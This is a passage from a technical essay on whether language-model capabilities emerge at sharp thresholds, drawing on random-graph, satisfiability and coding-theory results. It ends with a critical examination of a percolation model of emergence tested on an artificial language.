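The conclusion about small sets is hard to apply to any actual network because the bound on their size can be enormous. For a property that holds half the time and has a total influence of at most 1, raising the probability to 90% could take a set of up to e^(4 × 10¹⁴) components under Hatami's bound, far more than any network has parameters. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* proves Friedgut's conjecture with a bound that is still exponential in the square of the total influence. Filmus and Minzer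 reduced this to an exponential in the total influence, and showed that any general bound must be at least that large. Their example has 2^K groups of K components, and the property holds if every group has at least one component on. Its total influence is at most K, yet no collection of sets with at most 2^K/1024 components each comes close to describing it.

Filmus and Minzer's version for non-monotone properties uses an ordered list. Each entry pairs a small set of components with a yes or no answer, and the first entry whose components are all on determines whether the property holds. Judging whether a bet was worth taking has nearly this form. The ability to work out expected values is first on the list, and the habit of following the misleading pattern is second.

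### Unequal frequencies

Skills differ most obviously in how often they are needed. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Theorists often assume a similar power law for skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this assumption from a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues, in which many separate jumps add up to a smooth fall in loss. But Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to divide language modelling into skills, let alone count how often each one occurs.

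If skills follow Zipf's law, a few of them account for much of the score on any test that samples skills as often as they occur. Suppose each question needs one of 10,000 skills, the skills' frequencies follow Zipf's law, and the pass mark is 50%. If a run learns each skill independently with probability p, its chance of passing climbs from 5% to 95% as p rises by about 0.22. If the skills were equally common, p would have to rise by only 0.016. Under Zipf's law, the most common skill alone accounts for a tenth of the questions, and the share of questions a run can answer varies between runs as much as it would with 58 equally common skills. With a million skills, the equivalent number is 126.

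This calculation treats every skill as equally likely to be learned, but training usually teaches common skills first. Liu and colleagues showed this with parity tasks, in which a small network reads a string of 32 bits and reports whether an odd number of certain bits are ones. One task used the first two bits, and the other used the next two and appeared a tenth as often. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect. The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although its frequency suggests it should have taken ten times as long.

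The explanation concerns the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, each skill pulls the parameters in its own direction, with a strength that depends on how common the skill is and how much of it remains to be learned. Some optimisers move every parameter by the same amount at each step and use the gradient only to decide whether each parameter goes up or down. The common skill determines nearly all of these directions until the network has learned it, and then the rare skill does. The rare skill therefore takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. Under plain gradient descent, learning one skill doesn't slow the other, and the time to learn the rare skill grows in proportion to its rarity. Adam, the optimiser used in the parity experiments, falls between these two cases in the model.

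The chance that a network has learned a rare skill by a given point in training depends on the optimiser as well as the data. Learning skills in a fixed order also makes them unequal in a way that random draws do not. If common skills always come first, two runs of the same scale will tend to lack the same rare ones.

### Prerequisites

Skills also differ in which other skills build on them. Liu and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on three equally frequent parity tasks. Two tasks used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits. The network could solve the third task by combining its answers to the other two, and it began to learn the third just after it had perfected both. Because a four-bit task is harder than a two-bit task anyway, they repeated the experiment with a third task that used four bits unrelated to the first two tasks. The network learned that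 task much later, which suggests that it had reused the first two skills in the original experiment.

Whether prerequisites undermine a sharp threshold depends on what share of skills relies on each one. In Liao and colleagues' theory of basic and specialised skills, each specialised skill needs an average of three basic skills, drawn at random from the whole list. A learner with 95% of the basic skills can learn 86% of the specialised skills, and 66% of the specialised texts are useful to it. With 80% of the basic skills, these figures fall to 55% and 26%. Modest gaps in basic knowledge therefore greatly reduce what the learner can learn, but no single basic skill matters much, because each one supports only a small share of the specialised skills.

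If every specialised skill depended on the same basic skill, the basic skill would be a bottleneck. Suppose a capability needs the basic skill and half of 10,000 specialised skills, and a training run learns each skill with probability p. The chance of having the capability jumps from near 0 to about 50% as p passes 0.5. After that it equals p, so it reaches 95% only at p = 0.95.

### Peeling with common and rare skills

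Liao and colleagues' simplest calculation assumes that all skills are equally common. Their general equations also cover unequal frequencies, but they did not work out the following case, in which half of the skills are common (1.9 times as frequent as the average skill) and half are rare (0.1 times as frequent). Each text requires c = 5 skills on average, of which 4.75 are common and 0.25 are rare. As before, R is the number of training texts per skill.

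Let u be the share of texts that the learner understands at the end of the peeling, and let q be the probability that a skill required by a randomly chosen text is one the learner lacks. A requirement involves a common skill with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.05, so:

q = 0.95·exp(−1.9cRu) + 0.05·exp(−0.1cRu)

u = exp(−cq)

The test error is 1 − u. Solving the equations for these frequencies, for equal frequencies, and for an intermediate case gives:

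| Relative frequencies of the two classes | R at the jump | Error just before | Error just after | Less common skills learned just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.46 | 98% | 0.002% | Nearly all |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 98% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.37 | 98% | 13% | 45% |

When common skills are 19 times as frequent as rare ones, the jump comes earlier, but the learner has much more left to learn afterward. At R = 1.37 it acquires virtually every common skill but fewer than half of the rare ones. It learns the rest gradually, with no second jump. At R = 2 it has learned 60% of the rare skills and its error is 10%, and at R = 5 it has learned 91% of them and its error is 2%. Reducing the error to 0.002% takes about 19 texts per skill, compared with 2.46 when all skills are equally common.

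The jump comes early because 78% of the texts require no rare skill, and the learner can master the common skills from these texts alone. A separate calculation that leaves out all the other texts also gives a jump at R = 1.37. After the jump, the learner can pick up a rare skill from almost any text that requires exactly one. The only remaining obstacle is that many rare skills have appeared in few texts or none, and adding more text overcomes this gradually.

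This contrasts with Liao and colleagues' result that skills from different subjects emerge together. In one of their examples, texts average three skills from the first class and seven from the second, and the learner can pick up one new skill of each class from the same text. Both classes emerged at the same R, whether the first class made up a tenth of all skills or nine-tenths. The results differ because the texts in their example mix the classes more thoroughly. Only 5% of those texts contain no skill from the first class, and about 0.1% contain none from the second, so the learner can't get far with either class alone. The intermediate case in the table also has a single jump, in which the learner gains nearly all the skills.

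The same training run can therefore show a sharp threshold for one capability and a coarse one for another. Suppose the 1.9 and 0.1 frequencies apply and the skill graph is very large. A capability that requires most of the common skills appears at R = 1.37 in nearly every run. A capability that requires 60% of the rare skills also has a sharp threshold, near R = 2, even though the share of rare skills learned rises gradually there. But a capability that requires one particular rare skill has a coarse threshold. Its probability jumps from about 1% to 45% at R = 1.37 and doesn't reach 95% until R = 6.1. The gap between those two values of R does not narrow as the number of skills grows.

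### Heavy tails and hubs

Real frequencies probably vary across a range rather than falling into two classes. The clearest theorems about such cases concern satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause on a list holds. In 2-SAT, each clause contains two conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and holds if at least one of them is met. As random clauses are added, the problem eventually becomes impossible to solve. When all variables are equally common, the change from solvable to unsolvable has a sharp threshold, where the number of clauses equals the number of variables.

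*The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) extends this result to variables of unequal frequency. Let pᵢ be the probability of picking variable i, with variable 1 the most common. If p₁² becomes a negligible share of the sum of all the pᵢ² as the number of variables grows, the threshold is sharp, and the critical number of clauses is one divided by that sum. Otherwise the threshold is coarse. Under Zipf's law, p₁² is still 61% of the sum with infinitely many variables, so the threshold is coarse. If frequencies fall only with the square root of rank, so that the hundredth variable is a tenth as common as the first, the threshold is sharp.

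An uneven distribution can also remove a threshold from its usual range. *Bounds on the Satisfiability Threshold for Power Law Distributed Random SAT* (2017) studies problems in which each clause has three or more conditions and the number of times each variable occurs follows a power law. With three conditions per clause and a power-law exponent above 2.5, problems with few clauses per variable are almost always solvable, as in the ordinary case. If the exponent is below 2.5, large problems are almost always unsolvable, however small the fixed ratio of clauses to variables, because the most common variables appear together so often that the clauses containing only those variables contradict one another.

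Percolation behaves similarly in networks with hubs, which are nodes with very many edges. Suppose we keep each edge of a large random network with probability p, then follow a kept edge to the node at its end. If that node has b other edges on average, a cluster can keep growing only if pb is more than 1, so the critical value of p is 1/b. An edge is more likely to lead to a node with many edges, so b is the average of k(k − 1) divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of edges.

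If the share of nodes with k edges falls as k^(−2.5), the average of k² grows without limit as the network grows. The largest hub has roughly n^(2/3) edges, and b grows as n^(1/3), so making the network a thousand times larger lowers the critical p by a factor of about ten. In an infinite network the critical p is zero, and any positive p produces a giant component. Let w be the chance that an edge is kept and leads into the giant component. For small p, w is proportional to p√w, and therefore to p². The giant component's share of the nodes also grows as p², starting from p = 0.

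Nayak and Varshney's calculation with G(n,p) assumes that every skill in a layer is equally likely to be linked to every other. If a few skills instead appear in texts alongside almost all the others, tasks that use only these hubs and their closest neighbours could become possible long before other tasks, and the largest cluster could grow with no clear onset. Nobody has measured how unevenly skills are connected, so the strength of this effect in language models is unknown.

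### Symmetry within classes

A capability can have a sharp threshold even if not all of its skills are interchangeable. Suppose the skills fall into classes, and swapping two skills within a class never affects the capability. All skills in a class then have the same influence, and the argument behind Friedgut and Kalai's theorem still works, with the size of the smallest class, m, in place of the total number of skills. The window is therefore no wider than a constant divided by ln m.

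Dividing skills into classes widens the bound only a little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of class size. With 10,000 skills in 100 classes of 100, it is twice as wide as if all the skills were interchangeable. If some class contains a single skill, ln m is zero and there is no useful bound. The skills must also be independent and equally likely to be learned, although the probabilities can differ between classes if they all stay away from 0 and 1 and all rise at a reasonable rate as training runs grow.

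A capability can depend on skills of many different kinds and still have a sharp threshold, as long as it has no bottleneck. The skills don't have to form exact classes, because Lifshitz's condition requires only that fixing a few components never changes the property's probability by much. *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (2021) calls such properties "global" and treats their sharp thresholds as a consequence of the work of Friedgut and Bourgain.

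Bottlenecks are easier to test for than symmetry. Researchers could train many networks at a scale where half of them acquire the capability, then check whether having a particular skill predicts success. If the capability depends on that skill alone, a few dozen runs will show that the skill predicts success perfectly. If the capability instead requires any 5,000 of 10,000 independent skills, having a given skill raises the chance of success by only 0.8 percentage points, which would take tens of thousands of runs to detect. Experiments have found bottlenecks in attention patterns, which determine what parts of a text a network uses at each step.

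## How narrow is a threshold in a system of finite size?

A capability can have no bottleneck, meet every other condition of the theorems and still appear over a wide window, because the theorems guarantee only that the window shrinks to nothing as the system grows. A trained model has one size, and we can infer little about the window's width at that size from knowing that the threshold is sharp.

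In a finite graph, a sharp threshold can have a wider window than a coarse one. In the random graph G(n,p), connectivity has a sharp threshold, while containing seven nodes all joined to one another has a coarse one, because 21 edges are enough to guarantee it. The number of such groups is nearly Poisson, with a mean proportional to p²¹. For the chance of at least one group to rise from 5% to 95%, the mean must rise from 0.051 to 3.00, a factor of 58, so p must rise by a factor of 58^(1/21), or 1.21. For the chance of connectivity to rise by the same amount in a graph of a million nodes, p must rise by a factor of 1.32. Connectivity has the narrower window only in graphs of more than about 550 million nodes.

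### What the general theorem guarantees

Friedgut and Kalai's bound of C/ln N can be applied to a particular system only if the constant C is known, and Rossignol supplied it. For a symmetric monotone property of N independent components, the 5%–95% window is at most 2.94/s(N), where s(N) is ln N minus a correction that grows like ln ln N. The correction is substantial at ordinary sizes. With 1,000 components the bound is 0.999, so the window could cover almost the whole range of p. With a million components the bound is 0.56, and it falls to 0.1 only at about 2 × 10¹⁹ components.

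Some properties really do have windows of order 1/ln N. The standard example is the "tribes" function, which Kelman, Kindler and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Proof of the Fourier–Entropy Conjecture?*, credit to Ben-Or and Linial. It divides the components into equal groups, or tribes, and the property holds if every component in at least one tribe is on. All components are interchangeable, so the theorem applies. With m tribes of k components each, the probability is:

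f(p) = 1 − (1 − p^k)^m

With 125 tribes of 8 (1,000 components), f(p) rises from 5% at p = 0.38 to 95% at p = 0.63. With 62,500 tribes of 16 (1,000,000 components), it rises from 5% at p = 0.42 to 95% at p = 0.54. Multiplying the number of components by a thousand only halves the window, from 0.25 to 0.12. For very large N, a tribes function with its critical value at one half has a window of about 1.4/ln N, while Rossignol's bound approaches 2.9/ln N. Rossignol left open which constant is best for properties with a critical value of one half.

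Graph properties have more symmetry, and Kelman and colleagues improved Bourgain and Kalai's bound for them. If a graph property is still uncertain at p = 1/2, the slope of its probability there is at least of order (ln n/ln ln n)², which corresponds to a window of order at most (ln ln n/ln n)². The result has no explicit constant, so it can't be used to calculate the width of the window for a graph of a particular size.

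### Connectivity

At p = (ln n + a)/n, a large random graph is connected with probability close to exp(−e^(−a)). This probability rises from 5% to 95% as a increases from −1.097 to 2.970, so the width of the window relative to the threshold ln n/n is 4.07/ln n.

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91, so the relative width is 59%. The average number of edges per node has to rise from 5.8 to 9.9. For n = 1,000,000, ln n is 13.8, the relative width is still 29%, and the average has to rise from 12.7 to 16.8. A relative width of 10% would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ nodes, and a width of 1% would take more than 10¹⁷⁶.

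The limit formula is accurate even for small graphs. For n = 1,000, the exact expected numbers of lone nodes at the two ends of the window are 2.96 and 0.049, and the formula gives 3.00 and 0.051. The window is therefore wide because ln n grows slowly, not because the formula is inaccurate at this size.

### The giant component

The giant component emerges over a much narrower range. As *Multiscale genesis of a tiny giant for percolation on scale-free random graphs* (2021) explains, a large finite graph typically has no single critical value for this transition, only an interval called the critical window. Janson and Warnke (2016), in *On the critical probability in percolation*, describe the window for G(n,p) by writing

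p = 1/n + λ/n^(4/3)

The largest few clusters are all of similar size when λ is far below zero, and one cluster is much larger than the rest when λ is far above zero. In between, the largest clusters contain on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, and their sizes vary from one random draw to the next. The width of this window relative to 1/n is of order n^(−1/3), which is 10% for a thousand nodes and 1% for a million. The exact figure depends on how large a cluster has to be to count as giant.

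Janson and Warnke tested a proposal by Asaf Nachmias and Yuval Peres for locating a threshold without knowing the theory behind it. The idea is to measure the average size of the cluster containing a given node and find the p at which this average grows fastest in percentage terms. For G(n,p), that point lies inside the critical window, and one divided by the peak growth rate gives the right order of magnitude for the window's width. Janson and Warnke's numerical plot shows the peak near λ = 1, which is about 10% above 1/n for a thousand nodes.

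An ability that depends on the giant component can improve gradually even if the component appears within a narrow window. In Nayak and Varshney's theory, accuracy on a task that needs seven skills is at least s⁷, where s is the giant component's share of the skills in a layer. This bound reaches 5% when s is 65% and 95% when s is 99.3%. To get from the first point to the second, the link probability has to triple from 1.6/n to 5.0/n, where n is the number of skills in the layer. This is true for a thousand skills or a billion. Having more skills only makes the start of the curve's rise from zero sharper. Reaching a fixed pass mark, such as 50% accuracy, would still have a sharp threshold, because s varies little between random draws of a large graph.

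### How finite size rounds off a jump

The peeling process has a jump rather than a continuous onset, and coding theorists, who use peeling to repair damaged messages, have worked out what happens to such a jump in a system of finite size. In an infinitely long message, the decoder restores everything if the share of lost symbols, ε, is below a critical value ε*, and above that value it stalls. For messages of n symbols, Amraoui, Montanari and colleagues, in *Finite-Length Scaling for Iteratively Decoded LDPC Ensembles*, proved that, for codes in which each symbol appears in at least three check equations, the chance of stalling is approximately

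Q(√n × (ε* − ε)/α)

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and α is a constant that depends on the type of code. The curves for different message lengths are therefore stretched copies of one curve, and the window narrows as 1/√n.

In Amraoui and colleagues' main example, each symbol appears in three check equations and each equation contains six symbols. The critical value is 0.429 and α is 0.554, so the 5%–95% window is 1.82/√n wide, which is 0.058 for a thousand symbols and 0.0018 for a million. About four-fifths of α² comes from random variation in how many symbols the message loses, and the rest from variation in which ones it loses. They also conjecture a smaller correction that shifts the whole curve by an amount proportional to n^(−2/3). In this example, it lowers the critical value by 0.006 for a thousand symbols, so short messages fail at a slightly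 lower loss rate than the limit predicts.

Nayak and Varshney apply this formula to learning, with concepts in place of lost symbols. If a model can hold K concepts, the expected number it learns is approximately

K × (1 − u × Q(√K × m/α))

In this compact form, u is the share of concepts that a stalled run fails to learn, m is the distance from the critical point (positive on the favourable side), α absorbs the remaining constants, and Q is the probability that a run stalls. Because the system is finite, the average over many runs changes smoothly from one level to another instead of jumping, but each run still ends close to one level or the other.

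The amount of rounding depends on K, the number of concepts. Nayak and Varshney assume one concept for every 200,000 parameters. A model with a billion parameters then has 5,000 concepts, and 1/√K is 1.4%. A model with 200 billion parameters has a million concepts, and 1/√K is 0.1%. They chose the figure of 200,000 for their numerical examples and did not measure it. If the true figure were 2,000, the windows would be ten times narrower.

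Size also matters when a developer keeps the ratio of text to concepts fixed, because the chance of stalling depends on √K × m. In the code example, suppose the share of lost symbols is 0.01 below the critical value. Including the correction, the chance of stalling is 41% for a thousand symbols, 6% for ten thousand and practically zero for a hundred thousand. The share of lost symbols stays below the critical value throughout. The curve steepens around a fixed position, so the ability becomes reliable gradually over a hundredfold increase in size. If the share were above the critical value, the same increase would make failure practically certain.

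The square-root law applies only to large stalls. Amraoui and colleagues treat small failures separately, and these determine whether the learner acquires a capability that needs every skill. In Liao and colleagues' peeling process with a million skills and an average of five skills per text, the learner acquires nearly all the skills once there are 2.46 training texts per skill, but a few skills may appear in no text. The number of texts that contain a given skill is Poisson, and if its mean is ln n + a, the probability that every skill appears in some text is again exp(−e^(−a)). The probability of learning every skill therefore rises from 5% at 2.54 texts per skill to 95% at 3.36. This window is 29% wide, as it is for connectivity, while the window for learning 99% of the skills is of order 0.1%.

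### From p to computation

Developers control the amount of computation used for training, not p. Suppose p is proportional to that amount raised to the power γ. If p at the top of the window is r times p at the bottom, reaching the top takes r^(1/γ) times as much computation as reaching the bottom.

Nayak and Varshney's theory suggests that γ is 1/2 if p is proportional to the number of concepts. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and under their rule both increase in equal proportion, so the number of concepts grows as the square root of computation. Slower growth is also plausible. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, excess loss falls roughly as computation to the power −0.15. A tenth root, or γ = 1/10, serves here as a slow case.

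For connectivity in a random graph with a million nodes, r is 1.32. Crossing the window then takes 1.7 times as much computation if p grows as the square root of computation, and 16 times as much if p grows as the tenth root. With a thousand nodes, r is 1.70, and the factors are 2.9 and about 200.

| Property | Relative window | At n = 1,000 | At n = 1,000,000 | Extra computation at n = 1,000,000, square root | Same, tenth root |
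|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a triangle | Constant | 120% | 120% | 15 times | 770,000 times |
| Connected | 4.07/ln n | 59% | 29% | 1.7 times | 16 times |
| Tribes (n components) | Order 1/ln n | 48% | 25% | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Giant component | Order n^(−1/3) | Order 10% | Order 1% | About 1.02 times | About 1.1 times |
| Simple majority (n components) | 3.3/√n | 10% | 0.3% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |

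Nobody has measured how p depends on computation in a real network, and p need not follow a power law at all.

A window that is narrow in p can still take a lot of computation to cross if the critical value is close to 1. Janson and Warnke discuss n nodes arranged in a ring, where each node can have edges only to its two neighbours. The ring stays connected if at most one edge is missing. The window in p is only about 4.4/n wide, but crossing it means reducing the expected number of missing edges from 4.7 to 0.36, a factor of 13, however large the ring is. If the share of missing pieces falls as the inverse square root of computation, this takes about 180 times as much computation. A capability that requires nearly every step of a long chain to be right would behave like this.

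Developers also release models that are far apart in computation. If each model in a series uses ten times as much computation as the one before, a window 1.7 times wide falls entirely between two models about three times out of four, and the change then looks instantaneous. A window 16 times wide contains one or two models, but with only one model of each size, a smooth rise in probability still looks abrupt. Among the LLaMA-2 models in the Skill-Mix tests, the largest used about five times as much computation as the next largest.

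### What would n count in a network?

These widths all depend on n, and nobody knows what n is for a language model. Published counts of a model's skills, features or facts range from eight to trillions.

The smallest numbers come from lists of skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applied factor analysis to benchmark scores and found eight underlying skills, such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. That number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. It also counts the ways models differ from one another, not the pieces inside one model. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) lists 91 subskills in 14 domains, using categories from research on human cognition. The domains are not meant to be mutually exclusive, and some build on others, so the subskills are poor candidates for independent components.

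A second approach counts features, which are properties of a text that a network represents internally, such as being a question or mentioning dogs. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each internal state of the first as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries for the small model GPT-2 Small. The larger dictionaries contained some features that the smaller ones had missed, but also finer versions and combinations of features already found. For example, an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and are unsure whether any unique list of basic features exists.

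Theory does not set a useful ceiling on the number of features either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies a layer of d neurons that stores m features, of which at most k are active in any one text. It proves that a d of about k² ln m, up to a constant factor, is enough for a weighted sum of the neurons to recover each feature. For a fixed k, the possible number of features therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons squares it.

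Counting facts gives a much larger n. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, asked GPT-4.1 for all the facts it could give about one person, then about every named entity in its answers, and so on. They collected 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities, and about 75% of the statements were true. After they merged duplicates, the statements used 381,000 kinds of relation. If n counts every possible pair of an entity and a kind of relation, it is about 2.3 trillion, and the model filled in roughly one pair in 23,000.

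These counts depend on the method as well as the model. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the same procedure drew 101 million statements from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, but they covered only 2.9 million entities. Of these, 860,000 had ten statements and 66,000 had fifty. The prompt suggests 5 or 10 facts for obscure subjects and 50 to 100 or more for popular ones, which probably explains the round numbers. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found that requiring a standard format made a model's statements more accurate but reduced the share of known facts that it produced. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) treats the number of people in the GPT-4.1 collection, more than a million, as a lower bound on how many the model knows about.

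The next table shows the window each count would imply. The column for any symmetric property gives Rossignol's bound as a range of p, and the last two columns give widths relative to the critical value.

| What n counts | n | Any symmetric property, at most | Connectivity | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subskills in Fang and colleagues' taxonomy | 91 | No limit | 90% | 34% |
| Skills in a layer, as Nayak and Varshney assume | 1,000 | 0.999 | 59% | 10% |
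| Entries in the largest GPT-2 Small dictionary | 98,304 | 0.72 | 35% | 1% |
| Entities drawn from GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 0.47 | 26% | 0.1% |
| Statements drawn from GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 0.36 | 22% | 0.03% |
| Possible entity–property pairs | 2.3 trillion | 0.19 | 14% | 0.0002% |

If the components are the kind of skills people list, the general theorem rules nothing out, because its bound on the window is wider than the whole range of p. If they are facts, it rules out only very gradual changes. A narrow window therefore has to come from the particular property. A capability that works like a majority vote over millions of facts would switch on almost instantly, but one that works like connectivity would switch on more gradually, even with trillions of components.

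A larger n justifies a narrower window only if training runs learn the counted parts independently. Dividing a skill into more parts, for example by treating each pair of digits in addition as a separate skill, raises n without changing the network. So n should count the parts that one run can learn and another run of the same scale can miss, independently of the other parts. None of the published counts measures this, and the true number could be far below the number of facts, since a thousand facts that a network always learns together count as one.

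## Has a random-graph threshold been found in a trained network?

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of whether a network goes through a random-graph transition during training. They used an artificial language, where, unlike in natural text, an experimenter knows exactly how many pieces there are to learn and which of them go together. They found a change, and the point at which it occurs shifts roughly as percolation theory predicts. However, they did not observe a giant component, and other mechanisms could produce the same shift.

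### A language with a known graph

The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. A grammar arranges parts of speech into sentences of 4 to 75 tokens, and other rules determine which words can go together. In English, for example, a man can be tall but a telephone normally can't. Artificial words such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496" have no meaning outside the language, so the network can learn which properties suit which entities only from the sentences it is trained on.

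The entities and properties fall into ten classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Any entity can have any property of its own class, which makes 1.62 million valid pairs. But for each entity, Lubana and colleagues picked a random 15% of those properties, and the training sentences pair the entity only with these. The training data therefore contain at most 243,000 of the valid pairs, and the network has to infer the rest.

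They trained a small two-layer transformer on 128 new sentences per step, for up to 100,000 steps. Sentences almost never repeated, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. In 80% of the examples the network wrote a sentence of its own, in 10% it unscrambled a sentence, and in 10% it wrote a sentence containing given words. The results are averages over three seeds.

### Three phases of learning

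In the first phase, which takes about 100 steps, the network learns to write grammatical sentences. Its scores on the other two tasks remain poor.

The second phase begins at around 1,000 steps. The network learns which subjects and objects can go with which verbs, and its score on these "relative" constraints rises sharply from almost zero to almost perfect. Shortly afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on writing with given words also jump, mainly because it improves on sentences that need only grammar and relative constraints.

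The network takes longer to learn the "descriptive" constraints, which determine what properties an entity can have. During the second phase, its score on these stays slightly above the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. The third phase begins after several thousand steps, and by about step 10,000 the score is climbing steadily. It grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data and reaches 30% to 35%. Unscrambling of descriptive sentences starts to improve a little later.

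Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorising individual pairs could have produced a score of 15%, or at most 20%, by the start of the third phase. They conclude that the network has begun to infer pairs it has not been trained on. The calculation is questionable because it counts the learned pairs as a share of all 1.62 million valid ones. When the network generates its own sentences, it could score higher by only repeating pairs from training. A test on pairs that never occur in training would be more convincing.

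### The percolation model

To explain the third phase, Lubana and colleagues draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other. An edge appears when a training sentence first pairs an entity with a property. If training sentences pair "woman" with "eat", "student" with "eat" and "student" with "jump", a path of three edges connects "woman" to "jump". The network could then infer that a woman can jump, although no training sentence has paired the two. Once a giant component forms, paths like this connect a large share of all entity-property pairs.

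Suppose there are |E| entities and |K| properties, and each edge is present with probability p. An edge then leads on to about p|K| others at an entity and about p|E| at a property. By the same reasoning as for networks with hubs, the product of these two numbers must be more than 1, so the critical value is:

p = 1/√(|E||K|)

At this point the graph has about √(|E||K|) edges, which is 4,025 for the standard language. Dividing the language into ten equal classes leaves this total unchanged, because each class needs about 402 edges to form its own giant component.

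If the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the step at which the transition occurs should grow as the square root of the number of properties, |K|. Lubana and colleagues tested this by varying |K| from 14,800 to 38,800. Under the square-root rule, this increase should make the transition come 1.6 times later. If the network had to memorise every pair separately, the transition would come 2.6 times later, in proportion to the number of pairs.

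They divided the number of steps by different powers of |K| and looked for the power that made the curves bend at the same place. For the descriptive constraints it was 0.5, as the theory predicts. The curves for relative constraints did not move, which they also expected, since they had changed only the descriptive properties.

The curves for unscrambling did not fit this pattern. They lined up with an exponent of 1.5, so the transition came 4.2 times later over the same range. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this, but they suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with the complexity of the language.

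The appendices to the 2024 version of *A Percolation Model of Emergence* show that some of these exponents change with the number of entities and the measure used. With 1,800 entities, the exponent for descriptive constraints remained 0.5, but the one for unscrambling rose to about 2. Within the unscrambling task, measures based on how highly the network ranks a valid property gave 0.5, accuracy gave 1.5, and the likelihood of the correct sentence gave 2. When the network wrote its own sentences, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 fitted the curves for the probability of a valid property about equally well, and only the alignment of the curves' bends supported 0.5. Some of the plots also rescale the vertical axis.

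### Where the threshold should lie

The exponent describes how the transition moves, but the theory also implies where it should be. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so the network sees roughly 32 pairs per step and has seen 4,025 different ones after about 130 steps. In the loss curves, the third phase starts much later, between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties.

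One possible reason is that a network needs to see a pair more than once to learn it. Lubana and colleagues assume it must see each pair at least four times when they calculate what memorising could achieve. On that assumption, the giant component would form at about 7,300 steps, which is much closer. But the number of sentences needed would then grow faster than the square root of |K|, because a larger language takes longer to repeat any given pair. Over the range they tested, the transition would come 2.3 times later instead of 1.6 times later.

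A second possibility is that the network can follow only short chains. Just above the threshold, the paths inside a giant component are long, so a network that can use paths of at most three edges would need about seven times as many edges to connect typical pairs.

A third explanation is that the network might recognise that two entities belong to the same class once such pairs typically share at least one property. This does not require a giant component, but it needs still more edges, so a giant component forms long before then.

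| What the network needs | Predicted step, with 18,000 properties | Delay when properties rise from 14,800 to 38,800 |
|---|---|---|
| A path of any length, with each pair learned from one sentence | 130 | 1.6 times |
| A path of at most three edges, with each pair learned from one sentence | 1,000 | 1.9 times |
| A path of any length, with each pair learned from four sentences | 7,300 | 2.3 times |
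| At least one shared property between typical entities of a class | 1,300 | 1.6 times |
| Observed for descriptive constraints | Thousands | 1.6 times fits best |

These predictions are rough, but the literal percolation model correctly predicts how the transition moves, while misplacing it by a factor of at least eight. The shared-property explanation does at least as well on both. Lubana and colleagues themselves note that the point at which sparse links are enough to tell classes apart scales the same way as the percolation threshold.

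Changing the number of entities would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the number doubles, the percolation threshold should come 1.4 times later, whereas sharing a property should take twice as long. Comparing the timing of the transition between the original sweep over properties and the repeat with 1,800 entities would test this, but the repeat alone doesn't.

The square-root exponent is evidence that the network combines what it learns about different entities instead of memorising every pair separately. It does not show that the network does this through a giant component, because nobody measured the size of a cluster inside the network. Lubana and colleagues say it would be difficult to define what belongs to one.

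### A bend, not a jump

Even if the percolation model is right, the largest cluster grows continuously, as in G(n,p), and in proportion to the distance above the threshold. In a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the largest cluster joins about 2% of the valid pairs at 1.1 times the threshold number of edges, 18% at 1.5 times, 33% at twice and 89% at ten times.

Similarly, the network's scores on descriptive constraints are flat at first, then bend upwards and climb over tens of thousands of steps. The 2025 version of *A Percolation Model of Emergence* defines an emergent capability as one that improves "discontinuously", but the 2024 version's word, "nonlinear", describes the third phase better.

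The most abrupt change in the experiment is the jump in relative constraints at about 1,000 steps, which the percolation model doesn't cover. Its timing does not depend on the number of descriptive properties. Lubana and colleagues observe that it occurs just as the network masters the grammar, so it may depend on learning the grammar rather than on a graph becoming connected.

The experiment also builds in most of the assumptions that a random-graph theory needs. The links are uniformly random, the classes are equal and don't overlap, and each sentence is drawn independently. The experiment shows what a network may do when these assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for natural text. Lubana and colleagues give a general formula for graphs whose nodes differ in their number of edges. If the share of nodes with k edges falls as k^(−3.5), the largest cluster grows as the square of the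 distance above the threshold, so the onset is even more gradual.

These tests varied only the amount of data and the language. The network's size was fixed, so the tests can't show whether there is a threshold in the number of parameters.

### Graphs of neurons and connections

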